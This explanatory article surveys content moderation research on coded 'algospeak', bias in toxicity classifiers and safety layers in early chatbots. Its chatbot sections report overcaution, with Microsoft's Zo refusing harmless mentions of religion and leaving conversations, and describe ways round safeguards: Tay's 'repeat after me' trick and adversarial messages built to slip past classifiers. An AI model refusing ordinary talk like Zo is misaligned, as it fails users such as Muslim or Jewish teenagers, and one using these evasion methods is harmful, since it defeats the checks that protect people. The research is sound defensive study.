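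The creators guessed at the rules from what happened to their own videos, and some guesses are probably wrong. Outsiders can't check them because there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, according to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), an interview about another study of the practice. That study found that people of all backgrounds censored their own words, but those most afraid of suppression mainly belonged to marginalised groups. Many of its examples came from Black, transgender and queer creators. These groups' fear of worse treatment is enough to change how they write, whether or not TikTok does treat them worse.

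The codes don't last because "the platform learns," as Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, and people then move to new ones. His group saw some evidence of this when it searched TikTok for 70 known codes. Three, including "sewer slide" for suicide, brought up a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline instead of videos. The creators thought TikTok recognized altered spellings quickly but took longer to recognize invented words. Some had moved on to emojis, gestures and whispering. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) also describes codes that combine text with other media, so a text classifier gets only part of the message.

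A platform that adds coded words to its list will also catch people who use them literally. "Accountant" can mean a sex worker, "corn" pornography and "swimmers" vaccinated people, but accountants, farmers and swimming clubs use these words too. The interviewers had to discard videos that used "cornucopia" literally, because the word is also a code for homophobia. Adding "seggs" to the list also catches the sex educators, who then need another word even though their videos are harmless.

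Leaving the filter unchanged doesn't work either, because hostile groups also change their vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw was justified in retraining Perspective because of new slurs and coded words.

### What language models recognise

Large language models were trained on far more slang than any team of labellers could collect, and they can use the rest of a sentence to work out what an odd word means. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 judged between 79% and 82% of the posts correctly.

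Of two older methods used as baselines, a classifier that weighted words got 68.1% right and one that counted runs of characters got 68.4%. The researchers had put all the posts collected with a given keyword into either the training set or the test set, so that no code would be used to find posts for both. With the data split this way, the character method's advantage on misspellings almost disappeared, which is not surprising, since a new code need not resemble an old one.

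The researchers also tested a prompt that included a guide to eleven ways of hiding a meaning. The table shows GPT-5.4's recall for five of them.

| How the post hides its meaning | Posts | Recall without the guide | Recall with the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis and symbols | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Altered spelling | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Sound-alikes | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Shortened forms | 240 | 59% | 72% |
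| Ordinary words with a new meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |

With the guide, GPT-5.4 missed 6% of the posts with altered spelling but 29% of those that gave an ordinary expression a new meaning. One example of the second kind is "Keep Yourself Safe", which can stand in for a cruel phrase with the same initials. The guide raised the share of coded expressions that GPT-5.4 found from 48% to 62%, but it also led to more false alarms, and the share of its finds that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues advise against using such a detector to remove posts automatically, because a hidden meaning isn't necessarily harmful.

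Even these figures may overstate how well the models handle new codes, because the researchers found part of their sample by searching for terms from earlier studies, and many of those terms could have been in the models' training data. Results were worse on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of them coded. Without the guide, GPT-5.4 judged 58% of the reviews correctly, DeepSeek V4 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%. Answering "not coded" every time would have scored 51%. Although nobody had adapted the guide to Chinese, it improved all three models' scores and raised Sonnet's to 81%.

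Some well-known, normally spelled words are hard to classify because their meaning depends on who is speaking. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), GPT-4 scored posts for hatred of Muslims and missed a common Muslim first name used as an insult. The researchers think it treated the word as the target's actual name, which would be the right reading in most conversations.

Reclaimed slurs are the best-studied case, and there is little sign of progress on them since HateCheck. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on an existing set of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, for Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The paper compared the majority label with each system's classifications, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect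 and 0 is chance. Overall scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every score was below zero.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program could get 59% accuracy by always answering "reclaimed." Only two of the systems did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post.

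The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. WildGuard is designed to check chatbot requests, not social media posts, and most of the models date from 2024. The labellers were also told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. Even a better model could not always infer this from the text alone, so part of the disagreement is due to missing information about the speaker.

When Chance and Chang rewrote the policy given to ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, to allow reclaimed language, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model also became more lenient in general. The average probability it gave for a violation fell by 0.13 on reclaimed uses and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. The larger drop on reclaimed uses suggests that the instruction partly worked as intended, but at a fixed threshold the model would also let more real abuse through.

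## Bias against identity terms and dialects, found from 2018 to 2021

Toxicity classifiers were biased against identity terms and African American English (AAE) for different reasons. They scored comments containing the word "gay" too high because the training data had too few harmless comments with that word, though the labels were mostly right. For AAE, many of the labels are disputed. Adding more data helped reduce the bias against identity terms, but adding more AAE data labeled the same way would reproduce the bias against AAE.

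### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Jigsaw itself reported the identity-term problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes early classifiers, trained on Wikipedia talk-page comments, that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. A Conversation AI presentation lists scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam".

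The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in 0.5% of all training comments. Of the test comments from the same source, 9.6% were toxic. If the same share of training comments were toxic, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The last column below gives the same estimate for other words.

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Estimated chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
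|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

On this data, a classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of abuse is right more often than not. The neural network Jigsaw used could take the surrounding words into account, but the data had so few harmless uses of the word that training did little to make it do so. The imbalance was worst among short comments.

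Dixon and colleagues left the insults in the training data and added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share for each affected word down to the average for comments of the same length. They didn't need to label these passages, because encyclopedia text is almost never abusive. Of 1,000 passages they had checked, 99.5% were harmless.

### Templates and error gaps

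Ordinary test comments rarely contain these identity terms, so the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled each one with different terms. Sentences from "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" are labeled harmless, and those from "I hate all ___" are labeled toxic. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, any difference in error rates must come from the terms themselves.

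The main measure adds up those differences:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on the sentences containing term *t*. The same formula with false negative rates gives the false negative equality difference. Both differences are zero if the classifier's error rates are the same for every term. Dixon and colleagues compared their original model with one trained with the balancing passages added and with a control trained with 4,620 random excerpts from Wikipedia articles added.

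| Measure | Original | Random text added | Balancing text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gaps in false positive rate | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Summed gaps in false negative rate | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Each of the 51 terms can add at most 1 to the sum, so a single model could not reach a total of 74. The reported figures are probably sums over the ten training runs of each model. In that case, the average gap per term fell from about 14.5 percentage points to 10.4, which left more than two-thirds of the gap in place. The control shows that the improvement did not come merely from adding more text, and the balancing text barely reduced general accuracy.

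How much harm such a gap does depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead read high-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones as they go, comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner than others, which puts the other commenters at a disadvantage.

### From templates to real comments

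Equality differences depend on the threshold, and many of Perspective's users sorted comments by score without setting one. Dixon and colleagues therefore also proposed the "pinned AUC", which is the AUC calculated on a mix of comments containing a term and an equal number drawn from the whole test set. Jigsaw soon gave up on it. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the test set raised the pinned AUC for that word from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed. Real comments are never as balanced as the templates, so on real data the measure could make a biased classifier look better or worse than it was.

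The replacement came from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. It splits the comparison into three AUCs, each of which is the chance that a toxic comment outscores a harmless one:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless ones that do. A low value points to false positives for the group.
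- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic ones that do. A low value points to false negatives.

Another pair of measures, the average equality gaps, compares the scores of the group's harmless comments with those of other harmless comments, and does the same for toxic comments. These measures can detect shifts in score too small to put a harmless comment above a toxic one.

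On the templates, the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", meaning that a harmless sentence with that word received a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about some other group more often than not. By the sixth version, which Jigsaw trained with balancing text, the AUC was 0.91. It rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

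Results were less encouraging on real comments from the Civil Comments set, in which raters had checked 450,000 comments for mentions of social groups. About 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. For most groups, the sixth version did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst and Jigsaw had added the most text. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths. The sixth version did no better on comments about Black or Asian people, even short ones, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text for those groups.

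This pattern supports the diagnosis, since the scores improved where Jigsaw had rebalanced the data. It also shows the method's limit, because somebody has to think of a word before rebalancing the data for it. Dixon and colleagues had wanted to get rid of the hand-made list, and *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) proposed doing so by training the model not to concentrate on a few words.

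Jigsaw used its second Kaggle contest to look for better methods. A later program for scoring entries to the contest, mlebench's *jigsaw-unintended-bias-in-toxicity-classification/grade.py*, gives a quarter of the marks for overall AUC and a quarter for each of the three bias AUCs, averaged over nine groups. The average is a power mean:

M = (1/9 × Σ mₛ⁻⁵)^(−1/5)

Here mₛ is the AUC for group *s*. The negative power makes low values count for more. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but M is 0.83, so a team could not easily offset a poor result for one group with good results for the other eight. More than 3,000 teams entered. According to Conversation AI, the winners used BERT models and weighted training comments based on the identities they mentioned.

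### Tweets in African American English

Toxicity detectors can score a comment too high because of its dialect, even when it names no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

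They studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. One had about 25,000 tweets, found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Crowd-workers had labelled each as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other had about 100,000 tweets, labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

Neither collection recorded dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). That paper matched tweets that carried a location with US census figures for the neighbourhood to find which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. The model estimates the probability that a tweet is in AAE from its words alone. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the smaller collection and 0.35 with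 the "abusive" label in the larger one.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and counted its errors by dialect.

| Training data | Dialect | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | AAE | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| 25,000 tweets | White-aligned | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | AAE | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 tweets | White-aligned | 4.5% | 30.5% |

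The classifiers flagged acceptable tweets more often when they were in African American English (AAE), and missed problem tweets more often when they were in white-aligned English. In the larger collection, problem tweets included spam.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar gaps with a simpler kind of classifier in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five collections and ran them on tweets by users whose language was mostly "black-aligned" or mostly "white-aligned" according to the same dialect model. The classifier trained on the 25,000 tweets classified 17.3% of black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones. For "abusive" in the larger collection, the figures were 17.8% and 8.0%. The gap for harassment in another collection was much smaller, at 3.2% against 2.3%. Feminist and anti-racist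 activists, who were more knowledgeable labellers, had labelled one of the collections, but the classifier trained on it still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

### How skewed labels become skewed errors

An invented example shows how this can happen in a classifier that has no information about dialect. The data contains 1,000 tweets in AAE and 1,000 in white-aligned English, with 100 truly offensive tweets in each group. One harmless expression sounds rude to outsiders, and it occurs in 300 of the 900 harmless AAE tweets and 30 of the 900 harmless white-aligned ones. The labellers wrongly mark 60% of the harmless tweets with this expression as offensive and label all other tweets correctly.

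| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets mislabelled | 180 of 900 (20%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All tweets labelled offensive | 28% | 11.8% |
| Harmless tweets that the classifier flags | 300 of 900 (33%) | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |
| False positive rate according to the labels | 120 of 720 (17%) | 12 of 882 (1.4%) |

Most tweets with the expression are labelled "offensive", so a classifier that picks the likelier label flags all of them. This raises the error rate on these tweets from the labellers' 60% to 100%, and the overall false positive rate for AAE from 20% to 33%. A researcher who trusts the labels would measure a false positive rate of only 17%, because 180 of the wrongly flagged tweets are labelled "offensive" and so count as correct.

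### Could the difference be real?

The researcher would see the same numbers if the labellers had been right about those 180 tweets. Users of one dialect might write more tweets that deserve the label, which would make different flagging rates partly correct. A gap in false positive rates doesn't show that the labels were wrong either, because a word that occurs mostly in offensive tweets will also cause false positives in harmless ones. Sap and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect. Davidson and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out real differences between their two sets of tweets.

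The dialect model complicates this result because it estimates dialect from word frequencies. A swear word that is common in Black neighbourhoods can raise both the estimated chance of AAE and the chance of an "offensive" label. AAE is also not the same as race, since many Black Americans don't use it and some other people do. Sap and colleagues checked their result on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Their classifier labelled tweets by Black authors offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors, compared with more than twice as often when they used estimated dialect. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from the dialect model, but the gap by stated race does not depend on it.

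Davidson and colleagues tried to control for vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, either a reclaimed form of a racial slur or a common sexist insult. The gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on 25,000 tweets labeled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets containing the slur as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones. But almost every tweet with either word got some negative label in both groups, so this comparison mainly shows which negative label the classifier assigned.

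Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the two words explain. The slur appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged all of these tweets, the two words would explain only 3.3 percentage points of the nearly 14-point gap in the total share flagged as hateful or offensive. Other rude words and differences in subject matter could explain some of the remainder. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that certain topics in the larger collection were both associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive.

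The best evidence that the labels were partly at fault comes from an experiment by Sap and colleagues. Three groups of crowd-workers judged the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third read that the author was probably Black. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

| Question | Text only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
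|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both conditions clearly affected answers to the first question, but only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on answers to the second. Since the tweets were identical, real differences in toxicity between dialects can't explain these results.

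However, the workers who saw the dialect or race also read that certain words are usually harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of the information and a hint about how to use it. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what labellers know, but not which labels were correct.

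Researchers could check for a real difference in base rates of toxicity by having speakers of African American English (AAE) label a random sample of tweets from users who had stated their race. Pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two dialects would test the classifier alone, as Dixon's templates did for identity terms, provided that AAE speakers confirmed the meanings. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, knew of no dataset that people had labelled for both toxicity and AAE.

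Hartmann and colleagues note that they could measure Perspective's bias but not trace its source, because Jigsaw had published too little about its labellers and data. The size of the bias depended heavily on the sample. In tests by Sap and colleagues, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with African American English (AAE) in the 100,000 labelled tweets but only 0.06 in 100,000 random ones. Dialect therefore explained very little of the variation in scores among everyday tweets, though someone whose phrase scored 95% would still be affected.

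### Attempts to remove dialect bias

*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) kept the labels but changed how much each tweet counted when training a BERT classifier on the 25,000 tweets. The probability of calling an AAE tweet offensive fell from 36% to 19%. For hate speech, the rate fell from 5.8% to 4.3% on AAE tweets and rose from 2.6% to 3.1% on white-aligned ones, so a smaller gap remained.

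Xia and colleagues instead tried to remove information about dialect from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet. They trained a second network, the adversary, to guess the dialect from that representation. They then adjusted the representation until the adversary could do little better than chance, while still training the classifier to predict toxicity from it. With the 100,000 tweets, the classifier labeled 17.7% of harmless AAE tweets as abusive, down from 20.9%.

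With the 25,000 tweets the method failed, and the false-positive rate for AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Labellers had called 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. A rate based on 49 tweets has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the rise may be due to chance. Sap and colleagues used the same collection, so their figure of 46.3% should also be read with some caution, though a gap between 46% and 9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

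Xia and colleagues could not remove all traces of dialect without a sharp drop in accuracy, but accuracy here means agreement with the disputed labels. In the invented example above, the biased classifier matches 93.4% of the labels. A perfect classifier, which flags only the 100 truly offensive tweets in each dialect, matches 90.1%, so it would look worse.

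## Safety layers in chatbots before ChatGPT

Unlike comment moderators, the makers of early chatbots had to deal with strangers who enjoyed provoking the software into writing something vile, which the company then had to answer for. Between 2016 and 2022, developers tried to prevent this with three methods that chatbot filters still use: checking both the user's message and the bot's reply, preparing refusals in advance, and training on data from people hired to attack the system.

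### Tay and Zo

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and some users sent it racist ones. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, and some of them were openly Nazi. Microsoft then shut it down.

Accounts of Tay's safeguards differ. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) reports that other bot developers could not believe that Microsoft had apparently not even used a blocklist. But New America mentions prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner's death in a police chokehold. In BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, people at Microsoft say that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. The same article describes a user who asked Tay for an antisemitic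 remark and got a polite refusal. He then started Tay's "repeat after me" game and dictated the remark himself. Refusing certain questions does not prevent this, because the user writes the answer. A blocklist applied to Tay's outgoing tweets would have stopped the slurs, though probably not a Holocaust denial in ordinary words.

Blocklists for bots had the same faults as those for forums. One popular list for Twitter bots, wordfilter, rejected any tweet containing a listed string, even within a longer word. Its creator told an interviewer that he would rather block "Pakistan" and "homogenous" than let a slur through. Schlesinger and colleagues object that the filter stops a bot from ever mentioning the country of Pakistan.

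Microsoft released Zo, its next English-language bot, nine months after Tay. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* found that Zo avoided whole topics, including Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit and Black Lives Matter.

*Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (Quartz, 2018) criticized Microsoft's chatbot Zo for avoiding too many topics, based on more than a year of chats with it. Zo responded sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes", but refused to talk about religion when the message was "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim". It also brushed off a mention of a bar mitzvah, though it was willing to chat about going to church on Sunday. If the user kept raising a topic it avoided, Zo left the conversation. Microsoft declined to explain the bar mitzvah reply, but Zo became somewhat more tolerant of a few terms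 after Quartz asked about them.

Zo's filter also missed remarks it was meant to stop. Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter who had asked about healthcare. This evidence comes from a few journalists' conversations, and Microsoft called such replies rare. Still, both kinds of error fit a filter that reacts to words in the user's message, as the bullying example suggests. Such a filter will refuse a harmless message that contains a listed word but let the bot bring up religion unprompted. For a Muslim or Jewish teenager, the result was much like the identity-term bias in Perspective.

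### Amazon's socialbots

Amazon encountered the problem through the Alexa Prize, a yearly contest launched in 2016. University teams built "socialbots" that anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could talk to. Many of the bots took material from Reddit. Reuters' *‘Kill your foster parents’* (2018) takes its title from what Alexa told a customer in 2017. Amazon traced the line to a Reddit discussion, according to Silicon UK's *Alexa Urges User To ‘Kill Foster Parents’ In Unsettling Incident*. Another bot made a sexual innuendo without using any recognisably sensitive word, so a blocklist could not have caught it.

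Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018), who ran the contest, describe how the teams handled this. Three teams checked the bot's output for profanity before it spoke. A fourth, Eve, sorted its blocklist into blatantly offensive words, words that often occur near offensive language, and words that might upset a particular person. The bot used words from the last group only with that user's permission. The Alana team checked user input with a classifier trained to recognise people who were abusing the bot, and then tried to steer the conversation elsewhere.

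In 2018 Amazon also gave every team a ready-made classifier. *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) describes how it was trained. The researchers had no large set of labelled conversations, so they labelled Reddit comments automatically. They ranked more than 5,000 forums by how often the comments contained any of about 800 blocklisted words, and trained a first classifier on the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first contest. They used that classifier and the blocklist to pick 10 million comments from the worst forums as offensive examples and 10 million from the cleanest as harmless ones, then trained the final classifier on all 20 million.

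The test set contained 5,929 messages that people had sent to socialbots, about a quarter of them offensive. The typical message was four words long.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of about 800 words | 24.6% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | 41.0% | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| Classifier trained on tweets | 65.3% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
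| Classifier trained on 20 million Reddit comments | 92.0% | 3.0% | 90.1% |

The blocklist was almost never wrong when it flagged something, but it missed three offensive messages in four. The Reddit classifier missed one in twelve. On traffic with one offensive message in a hundred, the same error rates would give the classifier a precision of about 24%. The paper's headline F1 of 95.5% also overstates how well it detects offensive messages, because it is an average of the scores for offensive and harmless messages, weighted by the number of each. For offensive messages alone, the precision and recall above give an F1 of about 91%.

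A classifier trained on the automatic labels can easily learn to flag any mention of the subjects that come up in angry forums, and the test did not check identity terms. The final classifier flagged a sentence of the form "X is the capital of Y", for a pair of places that the paper does not name. Khatri and colleagues count this as a success because the claim is politically sensitive. The classifier missed the insult "You've done so well for someone with your education level", which uses only ordinary words.

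### Build, break, fix

All these filters learned from text that people had written for other readers. Someone who is trying to get past a filter writes differently, and changes tactics when the filter improves. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, mostly researchers at Facebook, made such attacks part of the training:

1. Build: they trained a BERT classifier on the Wikipedia comments.
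2. Break: they asked crowd-workers to write messages that the classifier passed as safe but that the workers themselves thought unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance.
3. Fix: they trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments and all the successful attacks so far.
4. They then repeated the second and third steps.

From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. Workers could earn up to five points and had two tries at each, so they could learn from a failed attempt. The points were worth no money. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 messages. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who did not have to get past a classifier.

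| Messages | With profanity | With the word "not" | Workers' average score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offensive messages | 18.2% | 2.8% | |
| Round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 4.56 |
| Round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 2.56 |
| Round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 1.60 |

Profanity fell most sharply at the start, because the Wikipedia classifier already caught most of it. The workers turned to negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and insults that depend on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive. The workers' falling scores are good evidence that each new classifier was harder to fool.

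The researchers then compared the original classifier with two others, one trained additionally on the ordinary messages and the other on the attacks. The figures are F1 scores for offensive messages, in per cent. In the two lower rows, one test message in ten was offensive.

| Test messages | Wikipedia comments only | Ordinary messages added | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
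| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored 0.0 because the researchers kept only attacks that it had passed as safe. Comparing 41.8 with 67.6 is more informative, since those two classifiers had the same number of extra examples. Even that comparison somewhat favours the classifier trained on attacks, because the test attacks came from the same rounds as its training data. A fourth round of single messages against the finished classifier would have been a fairer test, but nobody collected one.

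The tradeoff was a lower score on Wikipedia comments, which fell from 83.3 to 78.0. Recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the share of flagged comments that were harmless almost doubled, from 15% to 29%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, which can change the subject, but Wikipedia's moderators would have had good reason to keep the old classifier.

In a final round, the workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to write an offensive next line that both the original classifier and the third-round one would label safe. This was easier than attacking with a single message. The average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89, and the lines were shorter, because the conversation supplied part of their meaning. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but harmful as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?"

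The researchers collected 3,000 such lines and trained several classifiers on them, with and without the preceding conversation. A BERT model whose input marked which text was the conversation and which was the new line had an F1 of 66.4 with the conversation and 59.0 without it. Without those markers, the gain from adding the conversation shrank to 3.7 points. Adding the conversation lowered the F1 of a simpler classifier, which averages the numbers representing all the words, from 37.1 to 23.6, presumably because the harmless earlier lines outweighed the last one in the average.

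A score of 59.0 without context is surprisingly high for lines that were supposed to be offensive only in context. Some were probably offensive by themselves. The harmless examples also came from an older collection of small talk, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two groups of writers apart.

### A layer around the model

Dinan's workers attacked a classifier, whereas someone attacking a chatbot tries to get the whole system to write something offensive. Xu, Ju and colleagues, also at Facebook, studied this kind of attack in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). They used BlenderBot, a chatbot that the company had trained on Reddit and then on politer conversations written by crowd-workers.

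Their main design was a safety layer, a classifier that checked the user's message and then the bot's answer, much as Amazon's current service does. If the classifier flagged either one, the user got a prepared reply. That reply became part of the conversation, so the bot could respond naturally to whatever the user wrote next.

Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of prepared reply. One was a fixed, noncommittal sentence that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The other changed the subject to one picked at random from 1,087 safe topics, such as Cheetos or the singer Gary Numan. They tested versions of BlenderBot that had learned to give these replies themselves. People preferred the unmodified bot to the one with the fixed sentence by 60% to 40%, but to the one that changed the subject by only 54% to 46%. The smaller difference could be chance, so the researchers used changes of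 subject from then on. These replies would suit insults better than distress. The paper does not deal with users who say they want to hurt themselves, for whom an abrupt change of subject would be a terrible answer.

To train the classifier, the researchers paid crowd-workers to talk to various bots and provoke them. Each conversation had 14 turns. The worker marked every bot reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those.

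At first many workers simply swore at the bots, which existing classifiers caught easily. The researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive subjects. The workers then wrote fewer offensive messages themselves but got the bots to produce more. They also succeeded more often later in a conversation, apparently because they had found that bot's weak points.

On test messages from the new collection, a classifier trained only on older data had an F1 of 60.7. Adding the new messages to the training data, each without the conversation before it, raised this to 78.3, and including the conversation raised it to 80.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from examples of how people attack bots and how bots respond, and only a little from the context.

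### Safety against conversation

A bot could avoid offending anyone by always changing the subject, so Xu and colleagues also measured whether people still wanted to talk to it. The first column below shows how often judges found a bot's reply acceptable in 180 conversations designed to provoke it. For the second, people read one conversation with the modified bot and one with plain BlenderBot, then chose which bot they would rather talk to at length. The last column shows how often the bot changed the subject in ordinary friendly chat.

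| System | Acceptable replies under attack | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | | |
| With a conversation classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| With a newer classifier trained on the same kind of data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier also trained on attacks on bots | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
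| With a sensitive-topic classifier only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| With the attack-trained and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Safety trained into the model, best version | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |

Of these preferences, only the 37% for the topic classifier is statistically significantly different from an even split. That classifier avoided politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating, much as Zo had avoided politics and religion. It made the bot less appealing and protected it less well than the offensive-language classifiers did. But it flagged different messages. The ordinary safety classifier flagged fewer than 10% of messages from conversations on those topics, which is reasonable for politics but less so for medical advice, where a polite answer can be dangerous.

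When the researchers combined the topic classifier with the one trained on attacks, the preference for plain BlenderBot disappeared, and they could not explain why. The combination also had the best safety score, 96.6% against 94.4%, but that is a difference of only four conversations out of 180.

The classifier trained on attacks seems to have avoided the trade-off best, stopping most of the bad replies while intervening in only 0.3% of ordinary turns. But it might have done worse in real use, because the test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, and the ordinary chats were small talk between crowd-workers and a bot. It might have intervened far more often with users who wanted to discuss a bereavement or a war.

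Blocking words as the model wrote its replies did very little to prevent offensive ones, because the model still produced them using permitted words. When BlenderBot continued Reddit conversations without any blocking, 1.7% of its replies contained a word from a standard blocklist, and an older safety classifier flagged 10.0% of them. With that list blocked, no replies contained a listed word, but the classifier still flagged 9.1%. With a longer list from Carnegie Mellon University, it flagged 7.9%.

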